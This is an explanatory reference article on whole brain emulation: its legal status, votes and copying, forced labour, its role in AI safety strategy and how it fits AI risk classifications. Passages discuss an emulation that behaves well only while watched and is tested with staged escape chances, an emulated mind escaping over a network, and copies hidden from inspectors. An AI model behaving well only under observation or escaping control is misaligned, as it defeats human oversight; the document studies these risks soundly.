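McKenzie and colleagues know of no jurisdiction where preservation of a person's brain may begin before legal death. Starting earlier would preserve the brain better, and people sometimes choose this for their pets. Under the best conditions now available for humans, a team waits nearby and usually begins within ten minutes of the heart stopping. A team that killed a healthy volunteer by scanning their brain would probably face a homicide charge, since in most countries the victim's consent is no defence to killing.

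Most American states define death as the irreversible end of either circulation and breathing or all brain function. A destructive scan would meet both tests, even if the scan were later used to run an emulation. The engineer's marriage would end, her life insurance would pay out and her property would pass to her heirs. Her emulation would start with no legal claim to any of it, including the file she was stored in and the chips she ran on. The engineer could prepare by leaving her money to a company with instructions to run the emulation, but human directors would control that company. If a court recognised the emulation as the engineer, it would also need a rule for cases where a second copy claimed the same property.

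Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require special legal protection for brain activity and information derived from it. It is unclear whether this covers a brain scan, because a scan of dead tissue records the brain's structure, not its activity. A judge might include it because the purpose of the scan is to reproduce that activity. Even then, the law would protect the engineer from misuse of her data, and it would treat her emulation as part of that data. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American maker of headsets that record brain waves, to delete the data it had collected from a former senator. If the engineer's relatives won a similar order over her brain scan, they could have her emulation deleted to protect her privacy.

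American state laws on AI are a more direct obstacle. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. Utah passed a similar law in 2024. The engineer's lawyer could argue that her intelligence was not artificial, since it grew in a human brain. The state could reply that software on chips is AI whatever its origin, and that the chips are inanimate objects. The laws would therefore probably exclude her, although their drafters are unlikely to have considered emulations. Legislatures could still ban cruelty to emulations without making them persons, as they already do for animals.

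### Votes and public money when people can copy themselves

Suppose a country does recognise emulations as persons and gives each one a vote. A candidate who expects to lose by 10,000 votes could run 10,000 more copies of a loyal supporter for the day of the election. The cost would depend on the hardware that each copy needed:

| Hardware for each copy | Cost of 10,000 copies for a day | Chips needed |
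|---|---|---|
| 20,000 chips at $40,000 an hour | $9.6 billion | 200 million |
| 20 chips at $40 an hour | $9.6 million | 200,000 |
| Future hardware at $20 an hour | $4.8 million | Depends on the chips |

The case in the first row would require five times the world stock of chips projected for the end of 2026, so early emulations could not swing an election this way. If hardware were cheap, a residence requirement would raise the cost, since the candidate would have to run the copies for months. But copies who earned their own rent would cost the candidate nothing, and a large employer of emulated workers might unintentionally acquire a bloc of voters.

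Refusing copies the vote would prevent this, but it would create a class of adults who must obey laws they have no say in. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider two principles that count against such a class. Under these principles, two beings that function alike and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if they run on different materials or came into existence in different ways. Shulman and Bostrom accept that digital minds very unlike ours may deserve different treatment, but say this exception does not apply to emulations.

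They judge a rule for copies by asking whether people would accept it for humans with the same abilities. If parents could make a baby every few minutes by putting garden waste into a machine, governments would probably limit births, so it may be fair for them to limit copying too. They suggest a quota of permits, or a bond large enough to meet the new person's needs. They do not conclude that every copy must have a full vote, and suggest that someone who makes copies might have to share her voting power with them.

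Vote-sharing would remove the reason to make copies for an election, but it would work less well as the copies became less alike. Suppose a city has 100,000 human voters and a million copies of ten engineers. The copies would make up 91% of the population and have ten votes between them. After twenty years they might have different jobs, friends and politics, but each would still have one hundred-thousandth of a vote. A quota would allow full votes for everyone the state had permitted to exist, but the state would still have to decide what to do with copies made illegally. Bostrom and Shulman think there might be practical reasons to limit the political power of such copies even if they have the same moral status as everyone else. Such limits would reduce the incentive to make them, but would penalise the copies for what their makers did.

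Copying would put similar pressure on public spending. If a country paid $20,000 a year to each of its ten million citizens and then admitted 90 million emulations, the same budget would give everyone $2,000. Shulman and Bostrom also consider allocating the money according to how much life it buys, which would favour minds that are cheap to run. Those would be humans at first, because $20,000 would buy more life for a human than for an emulation until running an emulation cost less than about $2.30 an hour.

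*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom fail to distinguish minds whose individual claims outweigh a human's from minds that outweigh humans only by their number. An emulated engineer would be in the second group, with no more right to public money than her human colleague. Only the number of copies would threaten the budget, so limiting copying would protect it without ranking anyone's interests below anyone else's.

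All of these rules would need voters to keep supporting them after humans became a minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to keep protections for humans. A government could do this with emulations by choosing whom to scan and copy. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is fair to arrange people's consent before they exist, and compare it to genetically engineering children to have particular dispositions. Copying volunteers who already support protections for humans would avoid rewriting anyone's mind, but it would let whoever selected the volunteers choose the electorate.

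*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* argues that Bostrom and Shulman's proposals are too conservative and too anthropomorphic, like an attempt to extend the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to beings it does not fit. This objection is weakest for emulations, at least at first, because their psychology starts out human. It is stronger against counting each copy as one person, since the number of people would then depend on how many copies someone had paid to run.

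### Forced labour, editing and hidden copies

Without threatening an emulated engineer, an owner could force her to work, because he would decide when she ran and what she remembered. Bostrom and Shulman propose that nobody should put a mind capable of informed consent to work without that consent. They add that consent is not enough, because an unusually compliant person could agree to unlimited copying, and the copies could form an enormous exploited underclass. Competition over pay would favour such workers. Bostrom and Shulman therefore want people to avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of their own creation.

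Bradley and Saad show how even a developer trying to be careful might mistreat an emulation. In their story, a company makes an emulation called Emma and wants to be sure that she will not harm anyone. But she might behave well only because she knows that someone is watching, as a prisoner might. The company therefore tricks her into believing that she has escaped and offers her false chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory and adjusts her mind. It also puts her through betrayal and bereavement to check that her values survive. All of this makes her safer to release, but it would be a serious wrong if the company did it to a human. Bradley and Saad count ten kinds of wrong in her treatment, including confinement, exploitation and having no vote.

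The scale of the story is far beyond current hardware, though a single emulation could suffer most of the same wrongs. One stage of Emma's training lasts about ten million years of her own time but just under two calendar years. At 20,000 chips per emulation and five times human speed, this would need about 20 billion chips, 500 times the stock projected for the end of 2026.

Bradley and Saad consider several defences the company could offer. It could give Emma enough pleasure to make her life good on balance. They answer, following the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, that having supported a colleague's pay rise does not entitle anyone to punch her, and that pleasure for later versions of Emma does nothing for the ones the company has deleted. The company could also argue that its rivals would treat emulations worse, but if every company reasoned this way, they would bring about the race they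 all feared. Training Emma to consent would not justify the company's treatment of her either, because she could not have consented to that training.

Safety and good treatment conflict especially severely for Emma because, as a blend of many people, she has no settled character at first. The emulated engineer would start with values that her friends already knew, so a company would have less reason to reshape her. Before the scan, she could also agree to a fixed period of confinement and some disguised tests, much as volunteers in psychology experiments agree to some deception. Her makers would still have reason to watch her closely, since her good conduct as a biological human would not show what she would do once she could copy herself.

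Bostrom and Shulman suggest guarding against coercive editing by letting an earlier saved state judge the result. A copy of the engineer from before the change would observe the edited version and could veto it. This would catch an edit that left the edited version unable to see what was wrong with it. An owner who controlled both versions could cheat by restarting the earlier one until she approved, so the review would have to run on machines he did not control.

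Owners could also hide their copies. Bostrom and Shulman want society to be able to inspect any hardware that could house a digital mind, including private computers, and to set up services like those that protect children from abuse. A full emulation would be hard to conceal because it would use so much electricity, but a distilled imitation running on 20 chips would draw about 14 kilowatts and could run in an ordinary building. It would be even harder to tell whether the imitation could suffer than whether a full emulation could, because distillation discards the wiring that functionalists rely on when they argue that an emulation is conscious.

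If inspectors found a thousand identical copies in identical virtual cells, the court would also have to decide how many victims there were. Kent asks whether living the same life many times counts many times or only once. Bostrom and Shulman think that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one. On that view, the offence is a thousand times worse than mistreating one copy, but a court that disagreed might sentence the owner as if there were only one victim.

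Inspection on this scale would give inspectors a great deal of power. Chomanski also thinks that protecting emulated people depends more on institutions than on individual ethics, but he expects several competing institutions to protect them better than one central authority. Competition would help most if emulated people could leave a bad protector for a better one. A copy kept hidden could not leave, so she would depend on an outsider with the right to search the building.

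## How emulation research could affect the risks from AI itself

Some of those who worry most about advanced AI have wanted emulation to come soon, even though owners could abuse emulated people. They fear an AI that is more capable than any human and has aims nobody intended. An emulation of a decent person would start with that person's aims, so building one first might be safer, or the emulation might help make AI safe. Others fear that emulation research would mainly teach people how to build more powerful AI.

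### What emulated researchers could do

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon compares designing a powerful AI that would keep us alive to threading a needle. Most ways of changing the world as much as such an AI could would kill us, and its aims could differ from ours far more than any animal's do. We would know relatively well what to expect from an emulation. Salamon does not see emulation as a lasting alternative to AI, because if human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster. She thinks they would probably also design it more safely.

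Emulation could reduce the risks from AI by giving researchers more time to work on safety. Salamon notes that the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If the leader in a race to build AI had a similar lead and ran its emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, they would have 4,000 years of working time before the rival caught up. At five times human speed, the limit estimated for current chips, they would have 20 years. That would still be useful, but only if the leader had a four-year lead and chose to spend it on safety.

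Salamon also cites a joke by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months as computers improve. Emulated researchers would speed up with the computers, so the AI programs they were testing would never seem to get faster and would be easier to supervise. This assumes that an emulation gains as much from a better chip as an AI does. It might not, because the many chips running an emulation have to wait for one another at every step.

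Interest in the idea revived when AGI began to look close. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) reports on two days of discussion among about thirty researchers near Oxford. Emulated people might supervise AI systems that biological people could not keep up with, or supply the human judgements that developers use to train those systems. According to the report, the strategy depends on three conditions: AGI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation greatly, and that effort must not create other serious risks. The participants gave varying predictions for when AGI would arrive, but tended to take early dates seriously.

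One of them, David Dalrymple, presented a plan that he thought might produce a human upload before 2040 if money were unlimited. He discussed it later that year with Sandberg, the AI safety researcher Lisa Thiergart and a host in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023), named after his online handle. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. The host described emulation's attraction as a third option besides slowing AI down or making these researchers more productive, because it would run the same researchers faster. Dalrymple roughly calculated that imaging one brain in ten years would take 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each, or $120 billion. If X-rays from particle accelerators captured enough detail, the equipment might cost only $3 billion.

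Several readers objected that the upload would not be able to learn. Dalrymple agreed that an upload made by any process he knew of probably could not form new memories. It might still be useful if people could split the alignment problem into pieces short enough for someone who cannot form new memories to solve, an idea called factored cognition, but he was very unsure whether they could. He also thought that even an upload that could learn would not save the world, which was part of why he had stopped pursuing the plan.

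Readers also disagreed about whether more time would be enough. One expected that ordinary alignment researchers, given a hundred years, would settle on a plausible-sounding answer that would kill everyone if used. Another thought a hundred years would probably be enough if the problem had a solution at all. Emulations running at five times human speed would take 20 calendar years to do a hundred years of work, and every AI developer would have to wait for the result and then adopt it. A third reader saw no reason to expect them to adopt it.

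### Whom to emulate first

A project of this kind would want to scan someone who was good at alignment research, could be trusted with unusual power and was willing to die in the process. The choice would matter a great deal, because all the early emulations might be copies of that one person.

One commenter on the dialogue expected few volunteers, and thought that anyone who did volunteer would be very unusual and possibly a dangerous fanatic. Others pointed to astronauts, soldiers and early mountaineers, who accepted serious risks for something they cared about. The first commenter answered that astronauts expect to come home, whereas the volunteer would face certain bodily death and then an uncertain revival, probably with a damaged mind.

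Someone who was already dying would give up much less, and one reader said he would probably volunteer if he had only weeks to live. But illness and strong painkillers might have changed such a person's brain by the time of the scan. There would also be very few candidates. If a thousand people could do the research and one in 200 of them became terminally ill each year, the project would have five candidates a year, before considering their characters or whether they wanted to be emulated.

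A project could learn only a limited amount from interviews and references about how a volunteer would behave as an emulation, because no one has ever been able to copy themselves. Like Shulman, Salamon suggests testing the emulation repeatedly from a saved state. She would then give it a carefully limited role, though she accepts that moral objections might prevent this. If the tests showed that the volunteer was unsuitable, the project would need another volunteer and another scan costing billions of dollars.

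An excellent researcher could also be mistaken about alignment, and a hundred copies of her would probably share the mistake and find one another's arguments convincing. A project that could afford two scans might do best to choose two people who had spent years disagreeing. A government or company might instead choose someone loyal to itself, which would make the emulation safer for its sponsor but not for others.

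### How an emulated person could go wrong

The case for emulation depends on the copy having the original's values as well as her abilities. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives biological reasons to doubt that it would. People can lose large amounts of brain tissue and still think and speak, but learning and emotion are easier to disturb. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotions, benzodiazepines impair new memories, and changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for how its neural connections change might therefore be coherent but have a different personality. According to the memo, uploading someone could easily produce a person who is "effectively drunk or insane".

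An accurate copy might not remain trustworthy either. 80,000 Hours notes that humans can be selfish and cruel, and that their motives might not survive such a strange environment. To compete with advanced AI, the emulated researcher would probably have to make herself more intelligent, which is a much larger change than taking a drug. She could accidentally damage her values, or she could succeed and be corrupted by power, since she would be far more capable than everyone else and depend on them less and less.

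Sources disagree about whether an emulated researcher's makers would notice a change in her character. 80,000 Hours suggests that we might understand emulations better than other kinds of AI, because we have so much experience of human minds. The memo predicts the opposite, since engineers can already see more of what happens inside a language model than inside a brain, and will have worked much harder to test and align the model. Both could be right, because a sister or colleague might quickly notice that the researcher had become colder, while engineers might find it hard to trace the change through 170 trillion synapses. Experience of people would also help less the more she altered herself.

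Sandberg, Thiergart and Dalrymple discuss a related danger of taking a shortcut to emulation by training a large AI model to predict brain activity. Such a model, described in their dialogue as "humanish", might look and act human but work differently inside. Thiergart worried that it could be powerful without being aligned. Lifelike behaviour would not reveal the internal difference, as the simulated fly with a worm's brain showed.

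A more modest proposal is to study an emulation as a working example of human values, without giving it any power. This would need less hardware, but one person's values might not represent everyone's. The memo also argues that researchers can learn most of what they need from language models trained on human writing and from questioning living people, which, unlike emulation, doesn't require anyone to die.

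### Why a half-finished emulation might be the dangerous one

Much of the knowledge needed for emulation could also be used to build AI. Salamon names computers, brain imaging and computational neuroscience as the three main inputs to emulation, and says that all three would also speed up neuromorphic AI, which is built on principles taken from the brain without copying any individual. According to 80,000 Hours, Bostrom thinks neuromorphic AI would be less safe than other kinds. Its developers might reproduce the brain's capabilities without the traits that make some people kind.

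An online essay published in 2026 extends this worry into a general argument against emulation research. Its author thinks the dangers of a finished emulation would be well worth accepting given the danger from AI, but expects trouble earlier, from partial brain emulations, which are working models of some of the brain's parts or algorithms. A partial emulation need not speak or think. A very accurate model of how one neuron changes over weeks might qualify.

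The essay argues that emulation research could bring AGI closer. To emulate a person, researchers would have to model many kinds of cell, brain regions and chemical signals, over periods ranging from milliseconds to weeks. Some of these are much harder to study than others, so researchers will be able to reproduce some of what makes brains intelligent well before they can reproduce a person. AI companies are better than neuroscientists at turning such partial results into products, and will use them. If AGI is likely to kill everyone, as the essay's author believes, bringing it closer makes things worse.

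The essay therefore claims that solving almost all of the problem would be great, but that solving between 5% and 95% of it would be quite bad. Nobody has measured these percentages, and there is no agreed way to measure how much of the problem a project has solved. The figures illustrate the idea that the harm begins early and the benefit arrives only at the end. Most projects that make real progress would stop somewhere in between.

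The usual way of filling gaps in knowledge could make this worse. If researchers don't know how a type of neuron learns, they can train an artificial substitute until the whole system performs well. A substitute that performs well is much easier to find than one that learns the way the human brain does. The essay describes a hypothetical system that behaves just like a person for 30 seconds, then drifts as its inhuman learning rules take effect. At the Foresight workshop, one group proposed a similar $10 million project to record a mouse's whole life on video and audio, then use machine learning to build a copy of the mouse without fully understanding its brain. Such a method would interest AI developers whether or not the copy was faithful to the mouse.

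The essay considers several ways to avoid the harm. A secret project could develop a human emulation without publishing anything, but it would need many people for many years, and some would leave, taking their knowledge with them. Outsiders might also learn a good deal just from hearing that a method had worked. Researchers could try to copy a brain without understanding it, but anyone who can copy a whole cortex can also copy a small piece of one and train it. Researchers could also leave out the slow changes that underlie learning. This would keep the most valuable algorithms out of reach, but the emulated person could think for only about a minute, and language models can already do much of what such a person could.

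One commenter would emulate flies, mice and monkeys before humans, and doubts that an emulated mouse could become superintelligent. The essay's author replied that someone else could make the model of the mouse's cortex many times larger and train it on other tasks. This is possible in principle, but no one knows whether a larger mouse cortex would outperform the AI systems companies already have. The author also concedes that neuroscience has contributed little to AI so far, and attributes this to how little neuroscientists yet understand. If so, we can't infer from past contributions what a much more successful project would reveal.

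### Whether mapping the wiring is safer

An AI safety researcher replied in the comments that some work on emulation could help without revealing much about how brains learn. He agreed that a project to build a complete human emulation would probably do harm, but made an exception for mapping the connections between neurons. A wiring map records a brain at a single moment, so it might show what an animal has learned but not how it learned it.

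His argument depends on a difference between the cortex and the structures that produce innate drives such as loneliness and compassion. He thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, which AI developers would most like to copy. Neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, along with the detailed map of one cubic millimetre, so mapping the rest of the brain would reveal little more about how the cortex learns. The structures behind innate drives consist of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with a particular function. Researchers now describe about ten of these groups a year, and at that pace 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A complete map could show which ones to study first.

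Knowing how those drives work might help people build an AI that cares about others. Companies would have little reason to find out, because they can build a capable AI without this knowledge. The researcher therefore expects this safety research to happen only if someone sets out to do it, whereas discoveries about learning would come anyway. He had in mind a basic map of the human brain by about 2040, or 2050 if money was short, followed by years of analysis. That would be too late to affect an AGI built in the next few years.

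The essay is sceptical, arguing that people have often accepted a small speed-up of AI in return for a large gain in safety, and that this has usually turned out badly because funders could not tell good projects from bad ones in advance. Publishing a wiring map would also make a partial emulation easier to build, though this concern is weaker for a map than for a set of learning rules. The worm's wiring has been public for forty years, and nobody has used it to build a working emulation of the worm or a better AI.

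### How much a research project would speed up AI

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts a number on the spillover. It estimates that investing $100 million in emulation before AGI would make AGI arrive about a day earlier. The calculation is

years gained = s × I / N

where s is the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, I is the investment and N is yearly spending on the kinds of neuroscience relevant to computation. The date of AGI does not appear. A longer wait would give neuroscience more AI progress to contribute to, but would also make $100 million a smaller part of total spending, and the two effects cancel.

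| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of yearly spending | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| How much sooner AGI arrives | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The 3% comes partly from a list of 20 major innovations in deep learning. Neuroscience strongly influenced only two of them: the neural network itself, from 1958, and the convolutional network, which processes images, from 1989. It had no influence on thirteen, including the transformer design behind today's language models. In the same analysis, the single most likely value for the share is zero. The high case allows for a 20% chance each decade that neuroscience would supply a missing insight and save five years. The expected gain would then be one year per decade, or 10%.

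The memo estimates the effect of an average $100 million of research, most of which would lead nowhere near a human emulation, whereas the essay is about a project that comes close. Such a project would cost far more and would presumably reveal more per dollar. Multiplying the memo's central estimate by 100, to represent a $10 billion programme, gives 77 days, and doing the same with the high estimate gives a year. Discoveries would not rise in exact proportion to spending, but a serious attempt at emulation could plausibly matter even though a small grant does not.

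Even one day is worth comparing with what the money would buy. The memo's author sees emulation reducing the risk from AI mainly in one situation, where governments have agreed to a worldwide halt in AI development and hold to it long enough for someone to finish an emulation. Bringing emulation forward then helps only if the halt would have collapsed just before the work was done. Suppose emulation takes T months from the start of the halt, early investment saves Δ months, and the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month. The chance that the saved time makes the difference is about

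h × Δ × e^(−hT)

This is greatest when h is 1/T, so that the halt lasts on average as long as the work takes. With T at 12 months and Δ at 0.3, the maximum is 0.9%. The author uses 0.3% because the timing will probably be less convenient. He puts the chance that the world both halts AI and has a use for emulations at 1%, and assumes that getting them in time would then cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying these three figures gives a risk reduction of about three in a million for $100 million.

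On these figures, the harm from losing 0.8 days of preparation before AGI could easily outweigh the investment's benefit. It would do so if an extra year of preparation reduced the risk by more than about 0.14 percentage points, and most people who fear AI enough to consider emulation as a remedy would probably expect a larger reduction than that. But all of these inputs are guesses, and if neuroscience now contributes nothing to AI, as the author thinks most likely, the investment would not shorten the time to prepare.

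### Two dangerous transitions instead of one

If emulation arrived first, people might still build other forms of AI, because emulations might be less intelligent than the best possible AI. 80,000 Hours, adapting an argument from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, warns that the world would then have to survive two dangerous changes. The total risk could be higher than if AI had come first.

Let A be the chance of catastrophe from AI if AI comes first, and E the chance of catastrophe from emulation if emulation comes first. Let A′ be the risk from AI for a world that has already survived emulation, and E′ the risk from emulation for a world that has already survived AI. The totals are

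AI first: A + (1 − A)E′

Emulation first: E + (1 − E)A′

E′ could be very small, because a safe and highly capable AI might help people to manage emulation, or leave them with little reason to build it. If E′ is zero, emulation first lowers the total only when

A′ < (A − E) / (1 − E)

With a 20% risk from AI and a 5% risk from emulation, emulation would have to reduce the later risk from AI to below about 16%. The figures below are invented to show how the comparison works:

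| AI risk if AI comes first (A) | Emulation risk (E) | AI risk after emulation (A′) | Total if emulation comes first | Compared with AI first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 10% | 14.5% | Lower |
| 20% | 5% | 18% | 22.1% | Higher |
| 20% | 15% | 10% | 23.5% | Higher |
| 50% | 15% | 30% | 40.5% | Lower |

If emulation is at least as dangerous as AI, developing it first cannot lower the total risk in this calculation, however much it helps afterwards. People who think AI is very dangerous have more to gain from trying emulation first.

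A′ is the hardest quantity to judge. Emulated researchers might spend decades of their own time on safety, and governments that had just dealt with one upheaval might handle the next one better. Earlier animal emulations would also give some warning. But the same researchers could build AI sooner, rival groups of copies could race to do so, and anyone building neuromorphic AI would have a complete working brain model to learn from. Salamon thought emulation would probably improve our chances overall, but she was least certain that anyone could make it arrive before AI.

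That uncertainty matters because nobody can simply choose the order. A research programme gives emulation some chance q of arriving first. If it fails, AI arrives first anyway, possibly sooner or in a more dangerous form because of what the programme revealed. Call the risk in that case A″. The expected risk of starting the programme is then

q × (total if emulation comes first) + (1 − q) × A″

Take the first row of the table, in which success lowers the total from 20% to 14.5%, and suppose that a failed programme raises the risk from AI from 20% to 20.5%. The programme then reduces the expected risk only if q is more than about 8%. This is a less absolute version of the essay's argument about half-finished emulations, since it allows a good outcome to justify some harm on the way if that outcome is likely enough. AGI will probably arrive well before emulation, so q is likely to be small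 for any programme that has to race against current AI development.

A worldwide halt to AI would raise q. One commenter on the essay argued that once governments had banned AGI research, paying for emulation would be the safest next step. The author replied that emulation research is AGI research and would produce the algorithms the ban was meant to prevent. Scientific American considers holding back the neuroscience and imaging that emulation needs until people better understand whether they want it, but notes that these fields have many other uses. A government that wanted to keep treatments for brain disease while restricting dangerous models would have to decide project by project. It could, for example, permit wiring maps and medical imaging but require a licence to build a working model of how the cortex learns.

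## How emulation is classed among the indirect effects of AI progress

A government that wanted to license models of the cortex would have to choose an agency to do it. An AI regulator would look for systems that misbehave, a medical regulator would protect the volunteers, and a competition authority would ask who owned the scans. The choice would depend partly on what kind of risk officials think emulation poses. Researchers have proposed several ways to classify AI risks, mostly with other dangers in mind.

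### Accidents, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, start from the common division of AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended, and misuse, where a person uses AI for an unethical purpose, such as faking a video. They add a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped cause a war that few of them had sought. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but their role fits neither category because the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them.

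Emulation could cause harm through accidents, misuse and structural change. It would be an accident if an early version of the engineer woke in distress because the modellers got a receptor wrong, and misuse if a thief copied her. The harm would be structural if she and others agreed to be copied and pay in their profession collapsed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention neither emulation nor digital minds, so this classification is an inference, but they do count lost jobs and weakened nuclear deterrence among AI's possible structural effects.

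They also observe that in many situations the risk would stay about the same if any one person behaved differently. By that test, emulation might become a structural risk only gradually. While only one scan exists, its owner's decisions could change a great deal. Once a thousand scanned people are competing for work, one engineer's refusal to be copied changes nothing, because somebody else will accept.

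Researchers disagree about how far back to trace the causes of an accident, and have drawn opposite lessons from a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that most accidents have one main contributor, that prevention should concentrate there, and that this car clearly needed to get better at recognising pedestrians. But according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would compare badly with competitors' cars. An emulation team under similar pressure might skip its animal tests. If the first emulated person then woke up damaged, either a better model of the synapse or an end to the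 competition between teams might prevent the next failure.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post that Jess Whittlestone helped to write, divides the risks that a structural perspective reveals into two groups. In the first, incentives push people to build or use AI dangerously, as at Uber. The second is "'non-AI' risks partly caused by AI", in which AI need not play any part in the final harm. For example, AI could speed up a risky field such as biotechnology, and malicious people could use the results to do damage. The post doesn't mention emulation, but emulation fits the second group well, though it could lower wages without any malice.

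### Where other classifications would put emulation

The philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes existential risks, which threaten humanity's long-term potential, from existential risk factors, which may not destroy that potential by themselves but make a catastrophe more likely or leave people less able to respond. War between great powers is the usual example of a risk factor, since it could push states to develop or use worse weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen apply the idea to AI that already exists or is close to deployment in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022). They describe how its effects on states, companies and citizens could contribute to nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and permanent repression.

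They discuss neither emulation nor digital minds, but the effects of emulation would fit into their scheme, one step further removed from AI. For example, AI could speed up brain mapping, one state could get emulated workers before its rival, and the rival could then consider attacking. Emulation could also be more than a risk factor. Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe includes a permanent dystopia, so a regime that used copies of loyal officials to stay in power for ever would qualify even if there were no war.

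*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. An accumulative catastrophe begins with smaller disruptions that weaken economies, governments and trust until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In the paper's example, a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents in 2040. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, rival blocs have split the world economy, and people can no longer tell real evidence from fakes. Weakened by these changes, societies that might otherwise have survived the blackouts collapse.

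Kasirzadeh also doesn't mention emulation or digital minds, but emulation could fit either the accumulative or the decisive hypothesis. A slow fall in professional pay would be one more disruption of the accumulative kind. A state whose output doubled every month would look more like the decisive kind, although Kasirzadeh defines that hypothesis in terms of superintelligence, and a very large number of ordinary human minds is not obviously superintelligence. Which pattern emulation followed would depend heavily on how many emulated people the existing chips could run.

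Turchin and Denkenberger classify catastrophes by how capable the AI is and by whose agency is involved (a careless or malicious person's, the AI's own, that of several interacting parties, or nobody's). Their summary table has no entry for emulation. The closest is "Humans replaced by non-sentient simulations", which they list under human-level AI, among tools that have no agency. That could describe emulation only if emulated people felt nothing and replaced biological humans. Because Turchin and Denkenberger define a catastrophe as human extinction or the end of civilisation, they also set aside suffering inside computer simulations. Emulation is arguably one of what they call "orphaned" risks, which are dangers that the literature mentions but current discussion leaves out.

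*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) comes closer to naming emulation. It lists "grand challenges" rather than sorting risks by cause. These are developments that would force people to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, and one of them is "AI agents and digital minds". That heading doesn't mention emulation, but Caviola and Saad's definition of digital minds includes brain simulations, so conscious emulations would belong there if MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term in the same way. Emulation would also bear on other challenges on the list, including highly destructive technologies, concentrated power, the lock-in of values and new competitive pressures.

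According to a summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, we should expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade, even if computing power stops growing. Sandberg's median date for emulation is 2064, which is 38 years away. At ten times the normal pace, 38 years of progress would take less than four years if scanning and cell culture sped up as much as everything else, which is doubtful.

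### Why people disagree about the label

Emulation is an indirect risk of AI if AI only speeds up neuroscience. The software that traces the engineer's neurons finishes its work before anyone runs her emulation, and it plays no part in what the emulation or her owner does next. On this view, the software's developers are responsible in roughly the same way as microscope makers.

Emulation becomes a direct risk if an emulated mind is itself a form of AI, as 80,000 Hours assumes. If an emulated engineer then escaped over the network, AI regulators would treat it as a loss of control over an AI system. People might argue over whether a full emulation is AI, but nearly everyone would say that a distilled imitation is. Her employer could therefore change how she is classed by switching to a distilled version that is cheaper to run.

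Others regard emulation as an independent technology that would arrive without AI. In Hanson's 1994 scenario, emulation comes before human-level AI, and Sandberg's forecast has no separate term for AI. This view is still plausible if "without AI" means without AGI, but it has become hard to defend if it means without any AI, because people would have to correct so much neuron tracing by hand.

The label "structural" also affects whom people blame. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah says that people who call a product failure an accident may still blame the maker, as many blamed Boeing for the failures of the 737 MAX. To him, "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. A firm that ran thousands of copies of the engineer might prefer that label because it would draw blame away from the firm.

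A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* borrows a more precise scale from law. It runs from intent, through oblique intent (the harm is a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of harm) and negligence (a chance of harm someone should have known about), to pure accident. If the firm knew what its copies would do to other engineers' pay, its conduct would be close to oblique intent. The developer of a neuron-tracing tool would be negligent at most, and only if emulation was near enough to foresee.

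### How emulation compares with other second-order effects

AI progress could cause several other dangerous changes even if no AI system misbehaves. One is molecular manufacturing, a proposed way to build objects with atomic precision. The entries in the comparison below are this reference's own judgements.

| Possible effect of AI progress | How far it depends on AI | How suddenly it could arrive | Does it create new actors with interests of their own? | How reversible it is |
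|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain emulation | Partly: it might arrive without AGI, but probably later | Over years, or within months of a working mouse emulation if very capable AI directs the work | Yes, if emulated people are conscious, and each copy would be one | Hard to reverse once copies spread, and deleting them might be killing |
| New biological weapons | Partly: states made such weapons without AI, which could help more groups to do so | A single release could spread within weeks | No | Deaths are permanent, and published methods stay known |
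| Molecular manufacturing | Unclear: AI might solve design problems that have held it back | Possibly abrupt, if the first machines could build more of themselves | Not by itself | Hard to reverse once designs spread |
| Weakened nuclear deterrence | Largely: it needs AI combined with better sensors | Gradual, though a crisis could escalate within hours | No | States can add decoys or hide weapons, but nobody can undo a nuclear war |
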